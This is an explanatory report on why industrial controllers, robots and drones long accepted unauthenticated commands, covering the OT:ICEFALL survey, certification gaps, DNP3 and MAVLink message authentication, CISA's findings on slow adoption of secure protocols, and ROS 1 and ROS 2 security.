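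Digital Bond called these products "insecure by design", meaning that they were designed without basic checks such as authentication. Ten years later, Forescout used the phrase in a larger survey, which it named OT:ICEFALL after the stop that follows Base Camp on the route up Everest.

In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) examined 45 product families from ten large vendors, chosen because they were common in the networks of Forescout's customers. For each, they read the manuals, recorded network traffic and reverse-engineered the software to see how it handled messages. They then listed the dangerous operations, such as stopping a controller or replacing its program, and checked what protected each one. A second person reviewed every finding.

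Every product family had at least one flaw that the researchers considered trivial. Forescout published 56 flaws in 2022, and its *OT:ICEFALL* gives a later total of 61 across 13 vendors. Wetzels and colleagues count 53. Of the flaws, 38% exposed passwords or other credentials, 21% allowed someone to tamper with firmware, and 14% allowed an attacker to run code on the device. Forescout gives the same percentages for both of its totals, so they probably describe the original 56.

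Only nine of the 56 flaws involved protocols with no authentication. Many of the others were failed attempts to add it, such as passwords sent unencrypted or built permanently into the product. The most powerful commands also had little protection. None of the systems required a signature on a new control program, 78% had unsigned firmware, and only 51% required any authentication before a firmware update. A physical switch can block reprogramming even when the network offers no protection, but only 17% of the devices had one with separate positions for running and programming. Those devices are still exposed whenever staff turn the switch for maintenance.

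Forescout sells products that monitor industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in findings like these, but the vendors could contest each flaw before publication. They changed the researchers' minds in fewer than five cases, and 10 to 15 disputes remained unresolved.

### What the certificates covered

Of the product families with flaws, 74% held some form of security certification, so a buyer could not rely on a certificate to mean that a controller checked who was sending it commands. Certification may still have reduced the number or severity of flaws, but this figure cannot measure that because every family in the survey had at least one.

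Wetzels and colleagues trace this to what the assessors examined. A certificate covers a defined part of a product, which may exclude the vendor's own protocol for programming the device, often the most dangerous protocol. Assessors also tended to check that a security feature was present without testing whether it withstood an attack. For example, they might record that a product had authentication because its engineering software showed a login screen. If only that software checked the password, the controller would still accept commands from any program that sent them without logging in.

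Some assessors sent malformed messages to see whether the device would crash. This works well for open protocols, but for a proprietary one the assessor needs the vendor's documentation or a lot of time to work out the format. The method also tests only robustness, so a controller can pass and still act on a well-formed message from an unknown sender.

The certificates' levels were easy to misread. The main industrial standard, IEC 62443, defines its levels by the threat a product should withstand, from accidental misuse at level 1 to attacks by states at level 4. It describes attackers in terms such as "moderate resources", which each assessor may interpret differently. Some vendors claimed level 3 or 4 without the certificate. Wetzels and colleagues also found flaws that the standard covered and assessors should have caught.

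Marco Ayala, an industrial security specialist at the engineering firm 1898 & Co., was more favourable, telling Industrial Cyber that many vendors had found hardware and code that needed repair through certification testing. This is compatible with the survey, since a product can improve a good deal without gaining authentication.

### A feature or a bug

Some vendors disputed that particular findings were flaws, and some argued that an insecure option kept for compatibility with older equipment is a deliberate feature. Emerson did not regard five of the reported issues as vulnerabilities and issued no advisories for them. Yokogawa refused to let the unsigned firmware in one of its controllers be assigned a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.

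Some industry specialists sympathized with this. Ayala said that most of the industry had known about Modbus and built-in passwords for over a decade, and that early programmers had focused mainly on real-time operation and reliability. He preferred to call the products "slow to adapt". Robinson disagreed that insecure practices had crept into OT, and suggested instead that "networks crept into OT".

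A Modbus controller that accepts commands from any sender is following its specification, which suited a cable in a locked building. That is fair as history, but it is a weaker defense of products that vendors kept selling with Ethernet ports. In *PLC Hacking*, Peterson (2011) agreed with the reply that everyone already knew about the problem, and called this "a huge failure" of the profession. In 2009 Digital Bond had shown fellow specialists that anyone could load firmware onto a Rockwell network card. It avoided publicity, and as far as Peterson knew, the weakness was still there more than two years later.

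The label matters because operators use CVE entries to decide what to protect first. A missing check that a vendor calls a feature may never get an entry, and a utility may spend its time on a minor bug that has one. At a US government conference in 2012, however, users of control systems resisted device authentication more than vendors did, according to the blog post *Project Basecamp* (2012).

### How far isolation held

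The practical alternative was to leave the controllers unchanged and restrict who could reach them. The case for this is strong because replacing the protocols means changing the devices and everything that communicates with them, often in plants that cannot stop. Forescout criticized the designs but expected replacing them to take a very long time, and it advised operators to separate industrial networks from office networks and the internet in the meantime.

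Paul Edon of the security company Tripwire told Information Security Buzz that industrial networks had traditionally relied on air gaps, meaning no connection to other networks, or on one-way data links. Rising costs and a shortage of skilled staff then led many organisations to run their sites from a central location, which requires a connection.

Searches of the internet show that some of these connections are open to anyone. Forescout found more than 5,000 devices of the types in its survey. In July 2024 Graham and colleagues put the number of industrial devices reachable over Modbus at more than 46,000. These counts can include false positives and do not show what each device controls. They also miss controllers that an intruder could reach by first breaking into something else, as in Lviv. No one knows how many devices exist in total, so the share that operators have isolated is also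 unknown.

Isolation also varies in strictness. Forescout recommends letting controllers accept connections only from specified engineering workstations. If properly enforced, this rule would probably have blocked the attackers' own machines in the Lviv attack. It would not have stopped TRITON, because that malware ran on a workstation the rule would have allowed.

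## Signed industrial commands and why few operators use them, 2000 to 2026

Isolation limits who can reach a controller, but a controller that does not check who sent a command will carry out commands from anyone who gets through. Standards bodies have therefore published secure versions of the main industrial protocols that add this check. According to MeriTalk, CISA wrote in February 2026 that such versions had existed for more than two decades without wide adoption. Some are newer (the secure version of Modbus dates from 2018), but operators have been slow to adopt the older ones too.

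### How DNP3 checks a command

Most of the world's power grids use a protocol called DNP3 to control remote equipment, and water and gas utilities increasingly use it too. With an add-on called Secure Authentication, a substation checks a critical command before carrying it out. Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner (2017), in *Secure Authentication in the Grid*, describe version 5, which dates from 2012. Suppose a control centre wants a substation to open a circuit breaker, and both hold the same secret session key:

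1. The control centre sends the command "open breaker 12". The substation does not act on it yet.
2. The substation replies with a challenge. This contains fresh random data, a counter that the substation has just increased by one, and the identity of the user giving the command.
3. The control centre uses the session key to compute a message authentication code over the challenge and the command together, and sends back the code.
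4. The substation computes the code itself from the challenge it issued and the command it received. If the two codes match, it opens the breaker. If they differ, it does nothing.

The code in step 3 is:

code = HMAC(session key, challenge and command)

If someone records this exchange on Monday and resends the command on Tuesday, the substation issues a new challenge with new random data. Monday's code was computed from Monday's challenge, so it does not match, and nobody can compute a new code without the key. The substation does not need an accurate clock for this, because it supplies the random data itself.

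The challenge adds two messages, so after one full exchange the control centre may send a command and its code together in one message. The code covers the last challenge and a counter, which must be higher than before. A recorded copy fails because its counter is out of date.

A session key works for one user, one substation and one direction of traffic. It expires after about 15 minutes or 1,000 critical messages, and the control centre then sends a new one, encrypted with a longer-lived "update key". Staff have to deliver the first update key by a secure route, for example on a USB stick. If a device stores its update key insecurely, the scheme fails.

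One part of the protocol checks commands, another replaces session keys and a third replaces update keys. The parts share keys and counters, so a proof about one part alone can miss an attack that combines several. Cremers and colleagues were the first to analyse all three together, using Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols and for attacks on them. They assumed an attacker who can read, block, change or insert any message on the network, and they set no limit on the number of sessions. The core design met its goals, which include stopping false, altered and replayed commands. They also showed that an attack reported in an earlier analysis does not work against the standard as written.

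The proof assumes unbreakable cryptography and a correct implementation, and does not cover an optional mode that uses public keys. Correct implementation is a large assumption, given how many of the flaws in Forescout's survey were failed attempts at authentication. In a letter accompanying the 2018 journal version of *Secure Authentication in the Grid*, the team added that it had no method for proving the absence of denial-of-service attacks. Such an attack could stop a substation from receiving any genuine commands, even if the substation rejected every false one.

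### What each protocol proves

Several of the other secure protocols use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web connections. The two ends prove their identities when they connect, usually with certificates, and then protect the traffic with temporary shared keys.

| Protocol | What it proves to the receiver |
|---|---|
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | A holder of this user's key sent this command in reply to a recent challenge, and nobody altered it |
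| Modbus Security | The device at the other end of the connection has a valid certificate, which can also state its role, and nobody altered or replayed the traffic between them |
| CIP Security, for factory equipment | The device at the other end has a valid certificate or shared key, and nobody altered or replayed the traffic between them |
| OPC UA, for exchanging data between different makers' equipment | Which program sent the message and, where the site requires a login, which user |
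| IEC 62351, a family of standards for power grids | Depends on the part. DNP3's challenge comes from one part, and others protect connections with TLS |

A TLS connection identifies only the machine at its other end. If the control room's command passes through another computer, the controller authenticates that computer and has to trust it to relay the command faithfully.

Authorization remains largely the operator's job. Cremers and colleagues note that DNP3 has no explicit concept of authorization. Modbus Security can identify the sender's role to a controller, such as "maintenance", but that helps only if the controller has a rule about what maintenance staff may do.

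### Why operators leave them off

CISA interviewed people who own and run industrial equipment for its study *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, published on 10 February 2026. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that they worked in water and wastewater, transportation, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. Such interviews can identify the barriers but can't show how common each one is.

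The operators wanted authentication and integrity checks, and were most interested in message signing because it prevents false commands. CISA uses "signing" for any method that provides authentication and integrity, which would include DNP3's shared-key codes. Encryption provides secrecy, which many commands don't need. Letting an outsider start a pump is far more serious than letting one learn that it has started, which rarely matters.

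Many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, and worried that they would be unable to read their own traffic when monitoring the network or looking for a fault. This is a good objection to encryption but doesn't apply to signing, which leaves the message readable. A plant can also sign everything and encrypt only sensitive items such as passwords.

Cost was a main barrier. Upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the component itself, and some manufacturers charged a licence fee on top. Operators also had to pay for staff training and certificate management. They often compared these costs with those of dividing up and monitoring the network, which they found more predictable and easier to justify. According to GovWin's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), cost did drive operators to choose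 network division and monitoring, but intruders, including Chinese state-sponsored groups, have repeatedly reached field networks that were supposedly separate.

Most of the operators also found certificates hard to deploy and maintain, and needed outside help. Part of the difficulty was that one team ran the field devices and another ran the certificate system, and often neither was fully responsible for renewing a device's certificate. Depending on a supplier is also risky. GovWin describes one owner in the study who had to remove an entire system after the vendor of its proprietary technology went out of business.

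Operators also feared that signing would take too long on slow devices. IEC 61850, a standard for substations, allows certain protection messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end. On a controller a hundred times slower than the server in Birgisson and colleagues' tests, creating a public-key signature with RSA would take about 46 milliseconds, while computing an HMAC, which uses a shared key, at both ends would take about 0.6 milliseconds. Shared keys could therefore meet the limit. But these protection messages often go to many devices at once, and if they all share one key, any of them can forge a message from the sender.

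Even operators whose equipment has security features often keep those features switched off. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, attributes this to simpler integration and compatibility with older equipment. Under "zero trust", a device is not trusted merely because it is inside the network. The agencies write that most operational technology networks still run without authentication or encryption. They prioritize signing over encryption, particularly where encryption could slow down a safety-critical system.

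### Gateways and gradual adoption

Where a controller can't support a secure protocol, the agencies' next best option is a pair of gateways, one near the control room and the other near the old equipment. The gateways authenticate each other and carry the old protocol through a protected connection, so nobody on the network between them can insert a command. The operator doesn't have to modify the controllers, which is a big advantage in a plant that can't stop.

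The controllers still don't check the commands they receive, so anyone who gets onto the network between the second gateway and a controller can command it as before. The gateways also protect all traffic that enters them, including commands from a hijacked workstation on the control room's side. They therefore wouldn't help against malware like TRITON, but they would help against outside machines like those in the Lviv attack, provided that these couldn't get behind a gateway.

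The other remedy is gradual adoption. GovWin reports that CISA advises operators to begin by signing messages without encrypting them, to accept even those that fail the check, and to tighten the rules as confidence grows. During the first stage, staff can find devices with missing keys or wrong settings before these cause an outage. But a controller in this stage still carries out forged commands and at most raises an alarm. The plant gains evidence of an attack, which unsigned Modbus doesn't provide, but an operator who never moves beyond this stage pays most of the cost of signing without getting protection from forged commands.

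CISA also suggests starting with remote access, traffic that crosses network boundaries, and uploads of firmware or control programs. Starting there makes sense because a new control program is one of the most dangerous things a controller can accept, and an upload, unlike a protection message, can wait a second for a signature check. An operator could therefore enforce signatures on uploads from the first day and leave routine commands in the trial stage.

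Some equipment will not get either kind of signing soon. In *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (Industrial News, 2026), Richard Groome of the security monitoring company e2e-assure said that hardware limits, vendor restrictions or safety certification can rule out changes to old systems. He recommended closer monitoring instead, which his company sells. In a notice to water utilities, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), WaterISAC predicts that industry will be working around these old protocols "for decades".

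### Should a machine obey an expired certificate?

Operators told CISA they worried that a device might drop a critical safety message because a certificate had expired. Suppose a control room's certificate has expired when an operator orders a valve to close because a tank is overflowing. The order is genuine, and refusing it will cause a spill. But the valve controller can't distinguish it from an order signed with a key copied from a retired control computer, and expiry dates exist partly to make such keys useless.

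The zero trust guidance calls signatures generally safer than full encryption, since "expired certificates will not halt operations if communications remain in the clear". This is true only if the operator sets the controller to accept readable commands with expired certificates. A controller set to reject such commands will ignore an order to close a valve, whether or not the order is encrypted.

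Some operators considered leaving expiry checks off early in a deployment and turning them on later. That avoids outages, but a stolen key then works until somebody notices the theft and revokes its certificate. It would be safer for the controller to raise an alarm when a certificate expires and keep accepting it for a fixed period, while still rejecting revoked certificates. Expiry often means only that somebody forgot a renewal, whereas operators usually revoke a certificate for a specific reason. The controller could also accept an expired certificate for some commands, such as closing a valve, but require a valid one to load a new control program.

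### Should an emergency stop need authentication?

A wired stop button works for anyone who can reach it, because a bystander who sees a robot about to crush someone has no time to log in. A person may die if the robot wrongly refuses a stop, whereas wrongly accepting one usually just loses the site some working time. The zero trust guidance similarly calls emergency access to equipment "non-negotiable" for staff. It suggests documented procedures and perhaps emergency accounts that are short-lived and closely audited.

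A stop command sent over a network is different because the sender may be far from the machine and may not know whether anyone is in danger. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity agency reported that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The agency knew of no fix. Letting strangers steer the robot is plainly worse than letting them stop it, but someone who can stop it at will can also make it useless.

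Stopping is not always safe either. A robot carrying shelves can stand still, but a drone will fall if its motors stop in mid-air, and a chemical process may overheat if its cooling pump stops.

If a machine is safe when it stands still, its designer can authenticate permission to run instead of authenticating the stop command. The machine moves only while it keeps receiving fresh, authenticated "keep running" messages. Pressing the stop button ends these messages, and a cut cable, a jammed radio or an expired certificate has the same effect. An attacker who blocks the messages can stop the machine but can't start it again. This design would be dangerous for the cooling pump, because any network fault would stop the pump. A remote stop command for a machine like the pump needs the same checks as any other command, and the site needs a wired stop button for emergencies.

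### Replacing the cryptography

A controller installed in 2026 may still be running in the 2040s, and nobody knows which cryptographic algorithms will be secure by then. It therefore needs crypto-agility, the ability to change algorithms without new hardware. In its study, CISA asks manufacturers for this and expects the change to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to resist quantum computers) to happen within the working life of products now on sale.

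The question became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government of new discoveries that affect the security of some of today's cryptography. The NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up the change. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and a White House office added that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

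The NSA told operators to look for methods outside its approved lists, but it did not identify a broken algorithm. The unapproved methods include all but two of the elliptic curves used for common signatures. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett (2026) is more cautious in *What do we do with keys?* but finds the same pattern. By standard estimates P-256 is about as strong as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, yet the NSA tolerates even 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems and makes no such exception for P-256. Google's Chrome browser is also phasing out trust in some P-256 certificates. A more innocent reading is possible because none of the listed methods had NSA approval in the first place, as Matishak and Martin note in *Feds* (2026).

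The effect on industrial commands depends on the protocol. DNP3's usual mode relies on shared keys, and the NSA listed only public-key methods, so the challenge and response described above should be unaffected. Modbus Security, CIP Security and OPC UA usually rely on certificates. A plant whose certificates use P-256 should plan to replace them, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384 for now. Replacing the certificates may not be enough, because a TLS connection can use an elliptic curve to agree on its temporary keys even when its certificates use a different algorithm.

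Operators can wait longer to replace a signature algorithm than an encryption algorithm. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once the algorithm is broken, but a forged command works only if a controller accepts it when it arrives. Operators therefore have until forgery becomes practical to switch algorithms and make every controller reject the old one. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable root of trust remains. A controller that accepts both old and new signatures for compatibility with older equipment is only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

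Many devices can't make the change. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. *Encryption in OT* (OT Security Notes, 2026) lists fixed firmware and small memories among the limits of industrial devices. Post-quantum signatures are also large. The smallest in ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes and would take about 2.8 seconds to send over a 9,600-bit-per-second Modbus cable. On such links, shared-key codes may remain the only practical choice.

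The process for updating an algorithm also needs protection. Many controllers accept new firmware without authentication, so an intruder could install firmware that skips the signature check instead of having to break the new algorithm. If a device does verify updates, the operator has to install the new algorithm while the old signature on the update can still be trusted.

Eight days before the NSA's warning, Nolen Johnson argued in CyberScoop's *Tomorrow's quantum threat is today's open door* (2026) that industrial operators should divide up their networks, list their equipment and fix basic controls before turning to post-quantum cryptography. That order is still right for a plant whose controllers obey any sender, because a stronger signature algorithm does not protect a device that never checks signatures. But a plant buying new controllers must decide now whether to require replaceable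 algorithms, because it may not get another chance for twenty years.

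## Robots and drones without authentication, 2007 to 2018

The most widely used robot software came decades after Modbus, but it also accepted commands from any program that could reach it. This software, the Robot Operating System (ROS), is an open-source framework for building a robot's software out of many small programs. *Why ROS 2?* (Gerkey, 2014) dates the start of its development to November 2007. Its developers first wrote it for the PR2, a research robot from Willow Garage. Engineers now call this first generation ROS 1.

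### How ROS 1 passes a command

Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009), in *ROS*, call each program a node. Nodes publish and subscribe to topics, as the machines in the warehouse do, but with no broker in between. A program called the master tells nodes where to find each other. Suppose a robot has a planner, which decides how fast to move, and a driver, which turns the wheels:

1. The driver asks the master who publishes on the topic "wheel speed".
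2. The master replies with the planner's network address.
3. The driver connects directly to the planner.
4. The planner publishes "0.5 metres per second", and the driver turns the wheels at that speed.

The master only gives nodes each other's addresses, so unlike a broker it cannot filter the messages they exchange. A topic may have several publishers, and the subscriber generally does not know who they are. If a second program registers as a publisher of "wheel speed", the master gives the driver that program's address too, and the driver acts on messages from both programs. The project's ROS Wiki warns that the master responds to any device that can connect to it, so an unauthorized user could read the sensors or move the robot.

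According to White, Christensen and Quigley (2016), in *SROS*, ROS 1 also sent all traffic unencrypted and could not detect messages altered in transit. It did not restrict which names a node could take or which topics it could use.

### Why a laboratory accepted this

The PR2's users were researchers with one robot and an excellent network, and Gerkey lists "maximum flexibility" among their needs. They were constantly rewriting and restarting one node while a dozen others kept running. Quigley and colleagues counted the ease of adding and removing nodes among the system's most powerful features. The system also let users record and replay any stream of messages, so that they could compare two algorithms on the same data. A strict freshness check would have interfered with this replay.

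DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) write in *Scanning the Internet for ROS* that the designers of ROS deliberately left out security because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. However, every PR2 robot shipped with a virtual private network (VPN), which lets only approved outside computers join the robot's network. This was reasonable for a single robot whose users all worked in the same laboratory, but it depended on every later user keeping strangers off the network.

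### Scanning the internet for robots

DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University tested how well users had done this. Between December 2017 and January 2018, they scanned about 3.7 billion public internet addresses three times, looking for computers that accepted connections on the port where a ROS master normally listens. They discarded machines that seemed to accept connections on every port and checked that the rest responded as a master would. They then asked each master for its lists of topics and settings, but read no sensor data and sent no commands.

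| What the master's lists suggested | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical robot, with sensors and moving parts | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| A simulated robot | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| A master with no other nodes | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Something else, such as sensors alone | 51 | 48 | 43 |
| All masters found | 144 | 122 | 102 |

Each scan found over 100 exposed masters but fewer than 20 apparent robots. The masters were in 28 countries, and more than 70% were on university or research institution networks.

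To check whether an exposed master meant an exposed robot, the team tested Herb2, a robot with arms at the University of Washington, with its owners' consent. Herb2 had been online for an important demonstration. From Brown, the team watched its camera feed at 1.5 frames per second and made it speak, using code the laboratory had published. To turn its neck, they first had to ask the laboratory for a file defining the command's format, because ROS rejects requests in the wrong format. That check exists for compatibility and would not stop anyone who had the file. The laboratory said some neck positions could have damaged the robot.

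The scan also found two of the team's own robots. One, a two-armed research robot called a Baxter, had been open to the internet for several months because nobody had removed a router setting after an earlier project. Even researchers studying this problem had made the mistake, which suggests that it was optimistic to rely on each laboratory to guard its own network.

A scan like this shows that robots are exposed, but not how likely anyone is to attack them. DeMarinis and colleagues inferred the hardware from topic names, so some of the hosts they counted as robots may not have been robots. They also missed machines that were switched off during the scan or used an unusual setting. Only 41 hosts appeared in all three scans. As with exposed Modbus devices, nobody knew the total, so the counts can't be converted to a rate. The team also set up a computer to log other scans for ROS masters.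 It recorded only the team's own scan, though they noted that one computer is weak evidence. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project* reported no known attacks on ROS.

The scan detected only robots that could be reached from outside their local networks. A robot behind a good firewall did not appear in the results, but it would still accept commands from any laptop on the laboratory's own network.

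### Nearly 50 flaws in robots on sale

Many robots on the market had similar weaknesses. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) examined technology from six makers for the security firm IOActive, including SoftBank's small humanoid NAO, Universal Robots' factory arms and Rethink Robotics' Baxter. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Important services on some robots required no password, and in some cases an attacker could bypass the password. Most of the robots also failed to check properly who was installing an application or updating the operating system. Some had default passwords that the owner could not change.

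IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) puts the number of robots at more than a dozen. Cerrudo and Apa did not have all of them, so for the missing ones they tested phone applications, firmware and other software. They said this did not affect the results, but the total therefore mixes flaws in robots with flaws in the software around them. They also described the work as a quick survey, not a full audit, so the total of 50 is more likely to be too low than too high. IOActive sells security assessments and publicized the findings dramatically. Fortune (2017) describes a video in which a NAO laughs and stabs a tomato with a screwdriver.

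IOActive warned the makers in January 2017. Firstpost reported that August that they had addressed only a few of the problems, though there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Rethink was an exception and appeared to have patched its major flaws in February 2017, according to IOActive (2017). In 2026, IOActive wrote that four of the six makers had replied, that two of them had promised repairs and never made them, and that one flaw had been patched after more than a year. It had just found the same kinds of flaws in three newer consumer robots.

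Cerrudo and Apa blamed this partly on robots that began as research projects and went on sale with no added protection. ROS was one of the frameworks they criticized. The robots on sale still relied on an assumption that was safe enough in a laboratory, and customers did not know about it.

### Repairing ROS 1

The simplest fix was to leave ROS unchanged and put it behind a firewall or VPN, as DeMarinis and colleagues recommended. Another option was Rosbridge, a gateway that gives web applications access to a robot. It could encrypt connections, hide chosen topics and require authorization, but all these features were off by default.

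SROS, which White and Quigley presented in 2016, gave every node a certificate and protected every connection with TLS. The certificate also listed what the node was allowed to do. In the example above, the planner's certificate would let it publish "wheel speed", but a camera's would not. If the camera node edited its certificate to add this permission, the certificate authority's signature would no longer match, and other nodes would refuse the connection.

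Writing these permissions by hand for a whole robot would be daunting, as White and colleagues admitted, so SROS could draft them automatically by monitoring a working system. However, the drafted rules may forbid an emergency manoeuvre if the robot never performs it during monitoring.

SROS did not spread, for several reasons. *Announcing SROS! Security enhancements for ROS* presented a working prototype and invited others to help write the standard. The ROS Wiki described it as "highly experimental" and unfit for production. In a ROS forum thread, *Remote access tutorial extremely insecure*, one contributor asked whether SROS was easy enough for newcomers, and the person who replied did not know SROS well enough to recommend it. Meanwhile, the core developers had decided to build a second generation, ROS 2. Gerkey had written in 2014 that deep changes to ROS 1 were too risky because so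 many people relied on it. Work on security moved to ROS 2.

Even a finished SROS would have left factory robots exposed. According to the ROS Wiki, makers of industrial robots offered no authentication on the connection between the computer running ROS and the robot's own controller. SROS could have protected commands as far as that computer, but the controller would still have accepted any command sent over the connection.

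### A signed command to a drone

Drone developers chose a much lighter method. MAVLink is a common protocol for messages between a drone's autopilot and its ground station, the computer a person uses to control it. Version 2 introduced optional signing. The two ends share a 32-byte secret key, so the "signature" is what this report calls a message authentication code. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies 13 extra bytes for each message:

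| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 1 byte | Which connection the message uses, such as Wi-Fi or a radio |
| Timestamp | 6 bytes | Time since the start of 2015, in units of 10 microseconds |
| Code | 6 bytes | Proof that someone with the key made this message |

The sender computes the code with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

code = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link ID + timestamp)

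Suppose the ground station sends "land" at 10:00 and continues with routine messages. At 10:05 a recorded copy of "land" arrives. Its code is still correct because the message is unchanged. But the drone stores the latest timestamp it has accepted from this sender on this link, now almost 10:05, and discards anything older. Changing the copy's timestamp would make its code incorrect, and computing a new code requires the key. The drone tracks each link separately because a message sent over a slow radio may arrive after a later one sent over Wi-Fi.

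Unlike the DNP3 challenge in the previous section, this method takes only one message, but the drone has to keep track of time. If it has no earlier timestamp from a sender, it accepts a message up to one minute behind its own clock. MAVLink therefore advises saving the timestamp about once a minute. A drone running the PX4 autopilot software saves it during an orderly shutdown, but most users pull out the battery instead, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. The saved time then usually dates from when someone installed the key, so protection against replays after a restart depends on another time source, such as GPS.

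A 48-bit code has about 281 trillion possible values. An attacker sending 1,000 random guesses per second would need about 8,900 years on average to have one accepted, which is ample protection for a drone. Using the full 32-byte SHA-256 output would triple the data added to each message, from 13 bytes to 39. At 50 messages per second, the shorter code saves 1,300 bytes per second, which helps on a slow radio link. The key may be weaker than the code, because MAVLink allows users to derive it from a typed phrase, and a short phrase is much easier to guess than 32 random bytes.

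Message signing protects only drones whose owners switch it on. PX4 leaves it off by default, and turning on the setting does nothing until someone also installs a key over USB. Even with signing on, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message, including collision warnings, because they may come from equipment that can't sign. In March 2026 the default received its own CVE entry. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) rates it critical because, without signing, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message. The entry recommends turning on PX4's existing message signing.

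### What one fleet key proves

MAVLink's common software libraries support only one key per link, although the protocol allows more. An operator with several drones on one radio link may therefore give them all the same key. A valid authentication code then proves only that some member of the fleet sent the message. If a ground station and drones 1 to 3 share a key, drone 3 can order drone 2 to land by using the ground station's ID number.

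This matters little while every member works properly. But anyone who captures drone 3 can extract the key, which PX4 keeps on a removable memory card, and give orders to the whole fleet by posing as its ground station. The operator then has to replace the key on every remaining machine, which with PX4 means connecting each one by USB cable.

| Arrangement of keys | What a valid code or signature tells drone 2 | What to replace after losing drone 3 |
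|---|---|---|
| One key for the fleet | A member of the fleet sent this | The key on every machine |
| A separate key for each drone, shared with the ground station | The ground station sent this | Nothing on the other drones |
| A separate key for each pair of machines | One particular machine sent this | Nothing, once the others delete the keys they shared with drone 3 |
| Public-key signatures | One particular machine sent this | Nothing, once the others stop accepting drone 3's public key |

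Giving each drone its own key solves the problem if all orders come from the ground station, but it doesn't let drones authenticate each other directly. A separate key for each pair of machines does, but a ground station and 100 drones would need 5,050 keys. Public-key signatures need only one key pair per machine, though they are longer. In a 2026 ArduPilot forum thread, *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a developer proposed a post-quantum signature of 4,627 bytes. Another called it untenable for every message, and the first agreed, saying it was intended only for critical commands such as starting the motors.

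According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own key, while Unitree's robots have used the same credentials across a whole fleet.

Better keys would not add authorization to MAVLink. A receiver uses the protocol's signing rules to decide whether to accept a message, but those rules do not limit which commands a given key holder may send. A drone that needs the key only to report its position can also use it to order another drone to land.

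### How far the comparison with industry holds

Roboticists and early industrial designers both relied on a trusted network, and their products stayed in use after the network could no longer be trusted. The two fields are also directly connected. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, points out that the early programming languages for ABB, KUKA and Fanuc factory robots also had no security features, and that ROS left security to others.

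ROS 1 had less reason than Modbus to omit authentication. Modbus controllers had slow cables and tiny processors, while the PR2, which ran ROS 1, had workstation-class computers and a fast network. MAVLink's constraints were closer to those of Modbus because its radio links had little bandwidth. Modbus also predates the public internet, whereas by 2007 web browsers had been using authenticated connections for more than a decade.

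The old serial cable also gave Modbus a weak form of authentication because it allowed only one master. ROS 1 never had such a rule, since its designers wanted any node to be able to join. Drones and walking robots receive commands over open radio, often in public, so a locked building protects them less than it protected a pump controller.

Research robots should have been easier to fix than industrial plants that cannot shut down for updates, because their users change the software all the time. This advantage shrinks once a robot is sold as a product. Mayoral-Vilches estimates that robots stay in service for ten years or more and describes patching as "very rare", which is no better than in industry.

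## ROS 2 and its certificate-based security, 2017 to 2026

ROS 2, which had its first full release in December 2017, dropped the ROS 1 master and uses an existing industrial standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), for communication. When a DDS program starts, it announces itself to the local network. The programs already running reply, and each pair works out which topics they share. The programs find each other without a central program whose failure could bring down the whole system.

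With default settings, DDS lets any program join, so a ROS 2 robot accepts commands from unknown programs, as a ROS 1 robot does. But the DDS standard has an optional extension, DDS Security, that checks certificates and permissions. SROS2 is the set of ROS 2 features and tools for using it. According to Canonical's *Robotics security*, people often mistake SROS2 for a separate, secure edition of ROS 2, partly because its ROS 1 predecessor was a separate version.

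### Certificates, permissions and enclaves

Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, describes the design. The fleet's owner sets up a certificate authority and gives each program a folder of security files, called an enclave. Robot 1's enclave would contain:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Private key | Lets robot 1 prove its identity |
| Identity certificate | Ties robot 1's name to its public key |
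| Permissions file | Lists the topics robot 1 may publish and subscribe to |
| Governance file | Sets rules for the whole network, such as whether to admit programs without certificates |
| The authority's certificate | Lets robot 1 check the files of other machines |

The certificate authority signs the identity certificate, the permissions and the governance file. An owner can also use two authorities, one for identities and one for permissions. A warehouse's IT department could then issue the identity certificates while the warehouse supervisor decides what each robot may do.

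Two robots authenticate each other when they first meet. Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, describe three messages:

1. Robot 1 sends its certificate, a random number and a public value for agreeing on a shared secret.
2. Robot 2 replies with its own certificate, random number and public value. It also returns robot 1's number, and signs the reply.
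3. Robot 1 sends back both numbers, signed.

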